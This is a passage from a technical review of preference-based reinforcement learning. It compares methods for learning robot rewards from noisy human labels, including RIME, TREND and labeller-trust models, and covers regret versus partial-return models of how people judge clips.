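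The filter can also become very strict. With 30% of labels wrong, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which means RIME dropped labels to which the reward model gave a probability below about 0.38 and 0.49, respectively. By then, RIME was dropping nearly every Button Press label that disagreed with the reward model, so new labels could do little to correct the model. The changing threshold still did better than fixed ones, with a return of 741 on Walker compared with 468 for the best of five fixed values.

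### Starting the reward model from exploration rewards

The filter only works if the reward model has already learned something. RIME begins with no limit on $\rho$, so the filter keeps every label in the first batch, including the wrong ones.

Before any labels arrive, RIME trains the reward model during PEBBLE's exploration stage to predict the artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It also keeps the Q-function from this stage, which PEBBLE discards. In PEBBLE, the agent's performance drops when training switches to the reward learned from labels, because the new Q-function learns from a reward model fitted to a few noisy labels, and the policy loses much of what it had learned. With RIME's warm start, the drop was smaller and the agent recovered faster.

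Exploration rewards contain no information about what the user wants. They probably help with walking because a robot that moves through many postures is closer to walking than one lying still. They could be a poor starting point for a task that requires the robot to stay in one place, but Cheng and colleagues did not test such a task.

They did test the parts of the method separately, with some labels flipped at random:

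| Version | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button Press, 10% wrong | Button Press, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Dropping and flipping only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| RIME | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On Walker with 30% wrong labels, neither sorting the labels nor the warm start did much alone, but together they raised the return by 310. On Button Press, sorting the labels helped a great deal even without the warm start. The number of labels probably explains the difference. At this error rate, Button Press had 20,000 labels and Walker had 1,000, so the Walker reward model had far fewer examples to learn what a plausible label looks like.

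### Results with random flips

The main experiments used B-Pref's Mistake labeller, which reverses each answer with a fixed probability. Cheng and colleagues tested five error rates up to 30% and ran each setting ten times. These are the averages over all five rates:

| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 838 | 602 | 416 | 86% | 52% | 42% |
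| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| RUNE | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 537 | 539 | 140 | 43% | 15% | 6% |
| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 43% | 16% | 11% |

RIME did best on every task except Cheetah, where it tied with PEBBLE. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the low scores of RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and SURF that the pursuit of efficiency had made methods too dependent on good labels.

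RIME outscored PEBBLE on Walker even with correct labels from an oracle (959 against 877), so part of its lead has nothing to do with wrong labels. With the Myopic labeller, whose errors are systematic, RIME scored 952 on Walker and PEBBLE scored 763.

Simpler methods gave some of the same improvement. Cheng and colleagues added four standard techniques to PEBBLE and tested them at a 30% error rate. The best was to drop the labels with the largest losses, up to 30% of the total. This raised PEBBLE's success rate on Button Press from 22% to 74%, close to RIME's 80%. It almost matched RIME on Quadruped but fell well short on Walker and Hammer. The comparison favors this technique because its 30% limit equalled the true error rate, which nobody would know in practice.

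Another technique replaces cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, whose losses for the two possible answers always add up to one. This meets the condition Muslimani and colleagues gave for tolerating noise. Training with this loss reached 71% on Button Press but barely helped on Walker. Softening the labels, which brought only marginal gains in B-Pref, did not help here.

### How many extra labels errors cost

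RIME needs more labels as the error rate rises. With 500 labels on Walker, its return fell from 909 at 10% wrong labels to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of labels at 30% raised the return to 741. On Hammer, with 20,000 labels, its success rate fell from 47% at 10% wrong labels to 2% at 30%.

In the main experiments, every method therefore got twice as many labels once the error rate reached 20%, and four times as many on Hammer at 30%. Hammer then needed 80,000 labels, which would take 67 to 111 hours at the 2017 contractors' pace. A person labeling for that long would probably become less accurate.

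RIME still used labels more efficiently than PEBBLE. At a 20% error rate on Walker, RIME scored 806 with 500 labels, while PEBBLE scored 656 with 1,000.

When more than 30% of labels were wrong, extra labels stopped helping much. With 40% wrong on Walker, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 labels increased the return only from 498 to 555. In principle, enough labels should reveal the right answer at any random error rate below 50%, because most labels are still correct. At 50%, the labels carry no information, yet training on 10,000 of them still produced a return of 217, so a score that low does not show that the agent learned anything from the labeller.

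Offline methods have a similar limit. Yang and colleagues flipped labels at random on four Quadruped tasks, and every preference-based method they tested performed worse as the error rate approached 50%.

### Labels from students and crowd workers

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with the five students mentioned earlier. Their only instruction was that the Hopper robot should learn to do backflips. Each student trained one agent with RIME and another with PEBBLE, using 100 labels per agent in batches of ten. The program shuffled the clips from both agents together, so a student could not favour either method. Labelling took about five minutes, or 20 including waiting between batches.

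The students' labels contradicted an expert's backflip reward on nearly 40% of pairs. RIME still clearly outperformed PEBBLE, and its agents learned to do several backflips in a row. In 2017, the researchers had taught the same trick with 900 labels they provided themselves.

This is better than expected from the tests with random flips, where 40% errors badly hurt RIME on Walker and Cheetah even with 1,000 labels. The students therefore probably disagreed with the expert reward more often on some kinds of pairs than on others. They may have disagreed mostly on clips of similar quality, or they may have judged backflips by their own standard, in which case many of these labels were not mistakes. The study did not examine which pairs the students and the reward ranked differently.

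RIME's filter helped less in a larger test on human labels. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the filter to recorded behaviour and compared it with a standard reward model that uses every label. On six walking and running datasets labelled by 100 crowd workers, the filter raised the average score from 60.7 to 67.3. On five arm tasks with ten labellers, it made almost no difference on average (62.5% success against 62.7%) and lowered the success rate on three of them.

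Yuan and colleagues then flipped more of the walking and running labels at random. For each additional 10% of labels flipped, the filtered model lost about 2.5 points, while a transformer without a filter lost about 6.8. The filter therefore helped with random errors. They suggest that on the arm tasks, the filter removed labels for ambiguous pairs rather than mistaken labels, which only shrank the training set.

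### TREND: three models that choose labels for one another

A reward model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. To prevent this, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models on labels selected by one another. In each batch, every model selects the 60% of labels with the smallest losses, and the next model in a ring trains on them. The models start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they should not all select the same wrong labels.

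On Hammer with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the labels selected this way were correct. Out of 100 labels, 60 of them correct, the selection would keep 48 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, and discard 12 correct labels and 28 wrong ones. A version in which each model selected its own labels did worse than the ring but better than PEBBLE.

Keeping 60% of the labels suits a 40% error rate. At a 20% error rate, it means discarding at least a quarter of the correct labels. Huang and colleagues recommend matching the share kept to the expected proportion of correct labels, which again requires some idea of the error rate.

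TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy first learns to copy them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration stage. An added loss then keeps the policy close to the expert's actions during later training. On Button Press with 40% wrong labels, PEBBLE failed completely. The ring of reward models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. At the same error rate, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time with one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer.

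TREND outperformed PEBBLE and RIME even when Huang and colleagues gave all three the same demonstrations. But much of the result depends on the demonstrations, which are available only if someone can already perform the task.

### Errors that depend on what the clips show

All the flips in these experiments fell on pairs at random. People probably err more on some kinds of pair than on others. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Reddy Kethireddy and Das (2026) replace the single error rate with a function $N(A, B)$, the probability that the labeller reverses the correct answer for that particular pair. They define several versions:

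- **Similarity noise** is more likely when two clips look alike. In one version, the probability is one divided by the squared distance between the clips' recorded states and actions, up to a maximum of 1. A distance of 2 gives a 25% chance of an error, and a distance of 5 gives 4%. Another version measures the distance after a neural network has compressed each clip into a short list of numbers.
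- **Magnitude noise** falls on pairs that differ greatly in some physical quantity that might distract a viewer. For walking and running this is the size of the torques at the joints, and for robot arms it is how far the gripper moves.
- **Margin noise** reverses the labels on the pairs for which the reward model currently predicts the most similar returns. At a 20% error rate, it reverses every label on the closest fifth of pairs. The affected pairs change as the reward model learns.
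- **Hybrid noise** gives each pair a weighted average of a margin score and either a similarity or a magnitude score, and reverses the labels on the pairs that score highest.

The formula for magnitude noise has an odd feature. If $\Delta$ is the average torque in clip A minus that in clip B, the probability of an error is

$$N(A,B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\,\log(1+|\Delta|)}}$$

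A difference of 1 gives a 67% chance of an error, but listing the same two clips in the opposite order gives 33%. A real viewer's mistakes should not depend on the order in this way, and the study assumes they do not.

Li and colleagues also built an adversarial labeller to defeat RIME. It has access to the correct labels and reverses those whose wrong versions most closely match the reward model's predictions.

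They trained RIME with each kind of error at rates from 10% to 40%, with five runs per setting. These are its average final returns when 30% of labels were wrong:

| Kind of error | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similarity (direct distance) | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similarity and margin | 369 | 295 | 156 |
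| Magnitude and margin | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 |

At this error rate, every kind of structured error did more harm than random errors on Cheetah and Quadruped, but most kinds did less harm on Walker. Across all error rates, structured errors were worse than random ones in 65 of 96 comparisons on these three tasks and in 49 of 60 on three arm tasks. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

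The hybrids were often the most damaging. But for the mix of magnitude and margin noise, Li and colleagues tried several weightings and used a different one for each task and error rate, so this hybrid is closer to a worst case than to a typical labeller.

### Do methods without a filter do better?

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, which have no way to remove wrong labels, on the same errors. With structured errors, at least one of the three had a higher final return than RIME in 24 of 28 comparisons on Cheetah, 13 of 28 on Walker and 8 of 28 on Quadruped. The shares stated in the paper's text are higher than its tables of final returns support.

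This is a demanding standard, because RIME would come first only a quarter of the time if all four methods were equally good. RIME had a higher return than PEBBLE in 54 of 84 cases, but in only 10 of 28 on Cheetah. On the arm tasks, it came first in 33 of the 48 cases that all four methods shared.

Methods without a filter often beat RIME, but none of them was a better choice overall. In the worst cases, a filter can make the return much worse. With 40% of labels wrong on Cheetah and errors that combined similarity and margin, RIME's return was almost zero, while PEBBLE reached 280 and RUNE 240.

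TREND is missing from the comparison because its code was not public. It might respond differently, since it always drops the 40% of labels with the highest loss instead of using a threshold. Once the reward model predicts most clear pairs well, near ties would have some of the largest remaining losses, so TREND would drop many of them, whether or not their labels are correct.

### Why some wrong labels pass the filter

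RIME's filter catches a wrong label only if the reward model confidently predicts the opposite. Suppose two clips look alike and the model predicts returns of 10.2 and 10.0. A wrong label in favor of the second clip gets a probability of 0.45, well above the 0.23 cut-off in the earlier example, so RIME keeps it. RIME would also keep the label at the stricter threshold it reached on Walker, but it would catch a wrong label if the predicted returns differed by 3.

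Errors on near ties are hard to find, but they tend to do little harm. If one walk is worth 10.2 and another 10.0, an agent that learns to prefer the second loses almost nothing. An error on a pair where one option is clearly better can teach the agent that lying on the floor is better than walking. Li and colleagues use this difference to explain RIME's good results with similarity noise on Walker, where its return at a 40% error rate was 360, compared with 120 for random errors.

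The arm tasks show both effects. Similarity errors did less harm than random errors in 10 of 12 comparisons with PEBBLE, which uses every label, but more harm in 10 of 12 with RIME. The order probably reverses partly because RIME removes many of the random errors, which do more harm when they are kept, but can do little about errors on similar clips.

On Button Press, RIME still had a higher return than PEBBLE at every rate of similarity errors. On Hammer, it did worse than PEBBLE at error rates of 10% and 20% but better at 30% and 40%. With 10% errors, RIME's return was 1,378 and PEBBLE's was 2,002. RIME's filter may have removed useful labels there, although the study did not record which labels the filter dropped.

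Margin noise can be more harmful because it depends on the returns that the reward model predicts, not on the true ones. Early in training, the model may predict almost the same return for a cheetah that runs and one that falls. Margin noise then reverses the label on that pair, and the filter keeps the wrong label because the model doesn't strongly favor either cheetah.

Margin noise also makes every label wrong on the pairs it affects, which at a 30% error rate are the closest 30% of pairs. This breaks the condition Muslimani and colleagues set for their noise-tolerant loss, that fewer than half the labels on any kind of pair are wrong. Random errors at the same rate meet that condition. They leave about 70% of the labels on every kind of pair right, so the reward model can still learn the correct answers. Once the reward model has learned wrong answers from margin noise, later correct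 labels look implausible, and RIME may drop them. On Cheetah, margin noise reduced RIME's return from 473 to 182 at a 30% error rate, and from 309 to 2 at 40%.

### When structured errors did less harm

Near ties cannot explain why magnitude noise was often mild, because its errors fall on clips with very different movements. On Walker, RIME's return was 625 with 30% magnitude noise and 363 with random errors. On Sweep Into, the figures were 3,897 and 1,718.

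Li and colleagues suggest that such errors are easy to recognise because they share an obvious feature. Another possible reason is that clips with very different torques often have very different returns, so the reward model predicts the opposite preference with high confidence and RIME drops the wrong label. PEBBLE's results fit either explanation. Without a filter, 30% magnitude noise on Walker did more harm than random errors, cutting the return from 535 to 209. But PEBBLE's results varied widely between runs, and at a 20% error rate random errors did more harm.

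The adversarial labeller also failed on Walker, where RIME did better with it than with random errors at every error rate. Wrong labels that the reward model readily accepts are often on near ties and so do little harm. But on Quadruped, the same labeller reduced RIME's return from 313 to 85 at a 30% error rate, so whether near ties are harmless depends on the task. When a task requires a precise movement, two clips may look almost the same even though only one shows the skill the agent must learn.

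Designers who know what kind of mistake their labellers make can avoid the labels most likely to be wrong. For similarity noise on Walker, Li and colleagues discarded as many labels as there were errors, starting with those on the most similar clips. This consistently improved on RIME. When 30% or 40% of labels were wrong, keeping only the half of the labels on the least similar clips also helped, and this doesn't require knowing the error rate. CLARIFY avoids asking for labels on pairs that people find hard to tell apart. Labels from vision-language models may need the same treatment, because the models in this study made most of their mistakes on similar images.

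### Methods that do not judge each label separately

A method can allow for wrong labels without identifying them. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a large set of possible reward functions and removes those that conflict with the labels. Like ANOLE, the method tolerates a fixed number of wrong answers, which it sets by assuming a maximum share of wrong labels in each batch. With batches of ten and a maximum of 20%, it keeps any reward function that contradicts at most two labels in a batch.

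The method works with neural-network rewards. It makes no assumption about which pairs the labeller gets wrong, so structured errors cannot eliminate the right reward as long as they stay under the limit. But wrong reward functions may remain too, especially if the errors repeatedly favour the same ones. The designers have to guess the limit. If they set it too low, they can lose the right reward, and if they set it too high, each batch rules out very little.

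Knowing who gave each label makes another kind of structured error easier to handle. If one labeller consistently prefers the worse clip, RIME can only drop or flip those labels one at a time. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, instead learn a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each labeller $k$, together with a shared reward model:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}$$

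A positive value means the labeller usually agrees with the learned reward. A value near zero gives the labels little weight, and a negative value reverses them, so a labeller who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right.

Reversing the reward and every trust value leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so the labels alone cannot show whether the majority is right. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model at zero and give all labellers equal trust, so the larger group determines the direction of the learned reward. In simulations with three reliable labellers and one who tended to prefer the worse clip, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. It never did with one reliable labeller and three who tended to prefer the worse clip.

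They report that the method also outperformed PEBBLE and RIME on four simulated robot tasks in which most labellers were reliable. It could not have been used on the 2017 contractors' labels, because that database did not record who gave each answer. It also would not help when all the labellers make the same mistake, as they did when the robot hand only appeared to grasp the object.

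## What people judge when they label: return, regret and human datasets

The students who labelled clips for RIME often disagreed with an expert's reward, yet agents trained on their labels learned to do backflips. These disagreements may be mistakes, or people may judge clips by their own standard.

### Where human labels depart from the benchmark

Several offline studies share a small set of human labels. Kim and colleagues released the labels they had used for Preference Transformer. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, reused those for a walking robot, a hopping robot and a robot hand that handles a pen. They collected labels for other tasks by the same protocol, in which the labeller compares clips according to a list of desirable behaviours. Hopper, for example, should keep its balance and not fall. Each dataset has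 100 to 500 labels, so the largest would take 25 to 42 minutes to label at the 2017 contractors' pace.

Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the labels in one pen dataset and 55% in the other contradicted the benchmark reward, even though such a list is almost a reward function in words and should produce labels that match the benchmark fairly well. They treat the contradictory labels as noise.

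Random mistakes are a poor explanation for the 60% rate of contradicting the benchmark, because they can only push the rate towards the 50% expected from coin flips. Coin flips would reach 60% about 3% of the time in a dataset of 100 labels, and almost never in one of 500. The 55% is less clear, since coin flips would reach it about 18% of the time with 100 labels and 1% with 500.

The count may also overstate the conflict. An and colleagues describe the reward for these tasks as sparse, so many clips may earn the same reward. If picking a winner between two such clips counts as a contradiction, the rate can exceed 50% without anyone preferring a worse clip.

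Agents trained on these labels did surprisingly well on the reward that the labels contradict. CQL and IQL in the table are two standard offline reinforcement learning algorithms, and DPPO is An and colleagues' own method:

| Method | Trained on | First pen dataset (60%) | Second pen dataset (55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Benchmark reward | 44 | 42 |
| IQL | Benchmark reward | 54 | 51 |
| Preference Transformer with IQL | Human labels | 53 | 43 |
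| DPPO | Human labels | 76 | 75 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | Human labels | 70 | 89 |

DPPO's lead probably comes from its method, rather than from something the labellers knew that the benchmark reward leaves out. In the two IQL rows, which use the same learning algorithm, the human labels did no better than the reward. An and colleagues suspect that algorithms that learn value functions struggle with the hand's 24-dimensional actions.

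The recordings may also explain much of the score, because they include human demonstrations. Shin and colleagues had found that offline agents can do well on such benchmarks when every reward is the same. Training on randomly assigned labels would show how much the real labels contribute. Yang and colleagues' test with flipped labels did not include the pen tasks.

An and colleagues also replaced the human labels with labels from a scripted teacher. DPPO and Preference Transformer with IQL scored about the same as before, but Preference Transformer with CQL did much worse. The order of the methods did not change, because Preference Transformer with CQL was already the weakest of the three with human labels, but its gap to the other two grew enough to mislead someone deciding whether a method is worth using with people.

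*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct example of people rejecting the benchmark's choice. Five volunteers labelled clips of a simulated arm opening a window, with 400 queries in all. The screen showed the benchmark return above each clip, but only as a reference for pairs that were hard to judge. In comparisons like one the paper illustrates, most labellers still chose the clip with the lower return. Cao and colleagues explain that a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. Because the labellers could see the scores, they probably did not misjudge which clip scored higher. The paper does not report how often they chose the lower-scoring clip overall.

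Ratings of single clips show a similar pattern. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate clips of Reacher, Hopper or both, with 100 ratings per task. Each person chose how many grades to use, and the number ranged from four to twelve. People often gave different grades to clips with similar benchmark returns, which a simulated rater would rarely do because it sorts clips by return.

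Kharyal and colleagues take these differences as a sign that people express preferences the benchmark does not contain, but inconsistent grading could also explain them. On these two simple tasks, agents trained on human ratings scored only slightly lower on the benchmark than agents trained on simulated ratings, so the disagreements seem to have done little harm.

### How to tell a mistake from a different standard

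These results could mean either that people try to pick the clip with more reward and sometimes fail, or that they compare something other than summed reward. If people are making mistakes, a method should filter or outvote the contradicting labels. But if they are using another standard, those labels are the most informative ones in the dataset, and a filter such as RIME's may discard them.

In *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY*, people disagreed with the benchmark more often when two returns were close. This fits both readings, because close pairs are easier to get wrong and are also the pairs where another consideration, such as how natural a movement looks, can decide the answer.

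Showing people the same pairs again a few days later would be more informative. Careless mistakes should fall on different pairs the second time, while a stable standard should produce the same answers. Repetition won't expose mistakes caused by a misleading camera angle, though, because the same angle will fool the person again. Slower playback or a second camera angle should reduce mistakes without changing anyone's standard.

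The most useful test is to define an alternative standard precisely and check whether it predicts the labels better than summed reward does. The test works best on pairs where the two standards disagree. The best developed alternative is regret.

### How regret differs from partial return

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ if the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then behaves as well as possible. The difference between them is what the action cost, and a segment's regret is the sum of these costs:

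$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The best possible behaviour has a regret of zero, and any worse decision adds to it. The probability of a preference keeps the logistic form, but the segment with less regret is now the likelier choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

If nothing in the task is left to chance, the sum simplifies. Let $R(A)$ be the segment's partial return, $s_0$ its first state and $s_H$ its last:

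$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \left( R(A) + V^*(s_H) \right)$$

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal ten steps away, so $V^*$ is −10 at the start. One clip shows three steps towards the goal and another shows three steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −3. After the first clip, seven steps remain, so the regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. After the second, thirteen remain, so the regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. The partial-return formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret formula gives the clip that approaches the goal a 99.8% chance, which is surely closer to what a viewer would say.

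Return and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders, especially when the clips start in different situations. For example, suppose the reward at each step equals how far a window is open, from 0 to 10, and an arm can open it by 2 per step. In the first clip, the window is already at 8 and the arm does nothing for three steps, which earns 24. In the second, the window starts closed and the arm opens it as fast as it can, earning 2, 4 and 6, for a total of 12. An oracle that compares returns would label the first clip as better. But the first clip has a regret of 6, because the arm could have earned 30, while the second has a regret of zero. A study that scores labels against the oracle would count a person who picks the second clip as wrong.

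When outcomes depend on chance, a bad decision can turn out well. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 50 with a probability of 1% loses 0.5 on average, so buying it is a bad decision even for someone who wins. For such cases, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, distinguish a third quantity, the change in expected return. It is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value of the final state, minus the value of the first state, so it measures how things turned out, including the effect of luck.

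| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the goal | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps away from the goal | −3 | −6 | 6 |
| Buys a ticket and wins | 49 | 49 | 0.5 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Buys no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In deterministic tasks, the change in expected return is the negative of regret, so the two predict the same preferences. Regret and partial return also predict the same preferences in these tasks if both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends. The differences therefore matter most for short clips, which most methods show people.

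### What the regret model assumes and how well it fits people

A labeller who judges by regret must recognise good decisions. That is easy when an agent walks to a visible goal and hard in chess, where a beginner may not know which of two moves is better. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that people judge by regret is weaker when the labeller has less expertise. Their model also implies that people prefer a sound decision with a bad result to a lucky mistake. They suspect that people can judge by the decision or by its result, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

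Part of their case for regret doesn't depend on how people behave. They ask which kind of label would allow a method to recover the reward if it had unlimited labels on every possible pair. With labels based on regret, they prove that it can recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. For partial return they show three situations in which this can fail:

- **Labels without any errors.** These do not show how much more one clip earned, which an agent may need to know to decide whether a risk is worth taking.
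- **Attempts of different lengths.** Labels on clips of equal length leave the reward's offset open, and the offset can decide whether an agent should finish a task quickly or put off finishing.
- **Clips of a single step.** Comparing these cannot show how much weight later rewards should have.

Knox and colleagues tested the model on human preferences collected in a grid world, a small map of squares where a vehicle makes deliveries. Regret predicted the human labels better than partial return did. Reward models learned from those labels also tended to produce better policies when they assumed regret. This is good evidence against the usual assumption, at least on this task. The deliveries involved no chance, so the study cannot show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes.

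The delivery map is also very different from the robot-hand tasks. Nobody can calculate $V^*$ exactly for the pen tasks, and Yang and colleagues compared those labels only with the benchmark reward. Regret might explain part of the 60%, but so might ties or the labellers' list of desirable behaviours.

### What a standard reward model learns from regret-based labels

The difference $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is called the advantage of an action, so a segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. That means the regret formula can be written as

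$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_t A^*(s_t^A, a_t^A) \;-\; \sum_t A^*(s_t^B, a_t^B)\right)}}$$

where $A^*$ is the advantage. This is the usual Bradley-Terry fit with advantages in place of rewards. If people judge by regret and a method assumes partial return, the network that is supposed to learn the reward will learn the advantage instead. Knox and another group of colleagues examined this confusion in a follow-up study in 2024.

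The mix-up can be harmless. In the walking example, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards does best by walking straight to the goal, as it should. They even give it more guidance than the true reward would, since the true reward is −1 for every step in any direction.

The offset causes the trouble. Christiano and colleagues set it by shifting predicted rewards to an average of zero. If four-fifths of the recorded steps lead away from the goal, the average advantage is −1.6. After the shift, a step towards the goal earns 1.6 and a step away earns −0.4. The agent gains 1.2 each time it steps forward and back, so it can collect reward forever by pacing without finishing. This cannot happen if every episode has the same fixed length, as in most of the simulated robot tasks in earlier sections, because the offset then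 adds the same amount to every episode.

The same ambiguity exists for language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the 2024 study showed that the main way of fine-tuning them on preferences follows from either assumption. Only the derivation from partial return requires setting the discount to zero, which amounts to ignoring everything after the current response. The choice of assumption makes little practical difference when a label covers a single response, but it would matter more for labels on long conversations or on agents that work through many steps.

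### Training a policy without a reward model

Regret is awkward to use in a standard reward model because computing it requires the best possible behaviour under the learned reward, which changes with every update to the model. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that works on small maps. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna and others introduced in 2023, avoids the calculation by learning a policy directly from the labels.

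It can do this because of a known relation between advantages and policies. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic give the agent a bonus for varying its actions. With that bonus, the advantage of an action under the best policy equals a constant $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action. Putting this into the formula for preferences removes both the reward and the value function:

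$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha \left(\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^A \mid s_t^A) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^B \mid s_t^B)\right)}}$$

Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to fit the labels, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to each of three actions in the preferred clip and 0.2 to each of three actions in the rejected clip. With $\alpha$ at 1, the predicted probability of the observed label is 94%. The loss falls further as the preferred actions become more likely or the rejected ones less likely.

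DPPO starts from a similar idea but does not derive it from regret. It assumes that a good policy acts more like the preferred clip than the rejected one. For each clip, it measures the average distance between the actions shown and the actions the policy would take in the same states. If $d_A$ is the distance to the preferred clip and $d_B$ the distance to the other, training raises

$$\log \frac{e^{-d_A}}{e^{-d_A} + e^{-\lambda d_B}}$$

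The factor $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the policy from drifting away from both clips. Without it, distances of 0.2 to the preferred clip and 0.5 to the other would score the same as 1.2 and 1.5, because only the difference between the distances would matter. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.51 in the first case and 0.39 in the second, so the policy scores higher when it stays close to the preferred clip.

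DPPO uses the human labels to train a network that predicts preferences, then trains its policy on the labels this network gives to many more pairs from the recordings. As with SURF, a wrong answer may therefore spread to clips nobody has judged. An and colleagues note that their method does not model labelling errors.

Both methods avoid mistakes in a reward model, but they need labels that reflect the quality of the actions. In the window example, an oracle prefers the idle arm because its clip began with the window nearly open. Trained on that label, CPL would make idling more likely in that situation. A scripted teacher that adds up rewards is therefore a poor match for the labeller CPL assumes, and a person who judges decisions is a poor match for the one the usual reward model assumes. In An and colleagues' experiments, DPPO did about equally well with human and scripted labels, so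 the mismatch does not always hurt performance.

### Changing the labellers instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead keep the formula and try to bring people's answers closer to it. Their participants first learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They therefore knew the true reward, but the learning method was not given it. The participants then compared short paths.

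There were three interventions:

1. **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each path's partial return or its regret. Nobody told participants to use the figures. Each person labelled 35 to 50 pairs.
2. **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, saw an example of how to choose with it, and practised with feedback. They then labelled 50 pairs.
3. **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, a second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

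Only the last two could be used in practice, since a designer who can display the true reward does not need to learn it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the training experiment, but this time people trained on the delivery game and then labelled a different one, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. They also repeated the question experiment on a map with tunnels that move the vehicle to a random place. Because this map involved chance, they could try to steer people towards either regret or the change in expected return. To steer them towards the change in expected return, they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

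| Intervention | Target | People with intervention / control | Did labels fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
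| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

To judge the learned rewards, the researchers split the labels into training sets of various sizes and counted how often the resulting policy was close to optimal. They read the values in the last column off the curves by eye, so that column is weaker evidence than the one before it.

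Showing the numbers had a clear effect, which suggests that people do not work out these quantities accurately without help. Cao and colleagues' volunteers also saw returns on their screens, so their labels may have followed the benchmark more closely than they would have without the figures.

In the training experiments, participants taught to judge by partial return did so, but their labels surprisingly produced worse rewards than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what partial return can reveal. In the walking example, a labeller who adds up rewards must call the two clips a tie, which gives the reward model no information about which way to walk. An untrained viewer who ignores the formula gives a more useful answer. The paper concludes that every training intervention led to better rewards, but its own summary of results contradicts this.

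Training people to use regret had no measurable effect on their labels in the new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. There was also less room to improve, because the untrained control group already fitted the regret model more closely than the partial-return group fitted its own model after training. The control group's result supports the finding of Knox and colleagues with new participants and a new game.

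Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. On the map with tunnels, the wording meant to draw attention to the change in expected return significantly moved people towards regret instead, while the wording meant to draw attention to regret had no such significant effect.

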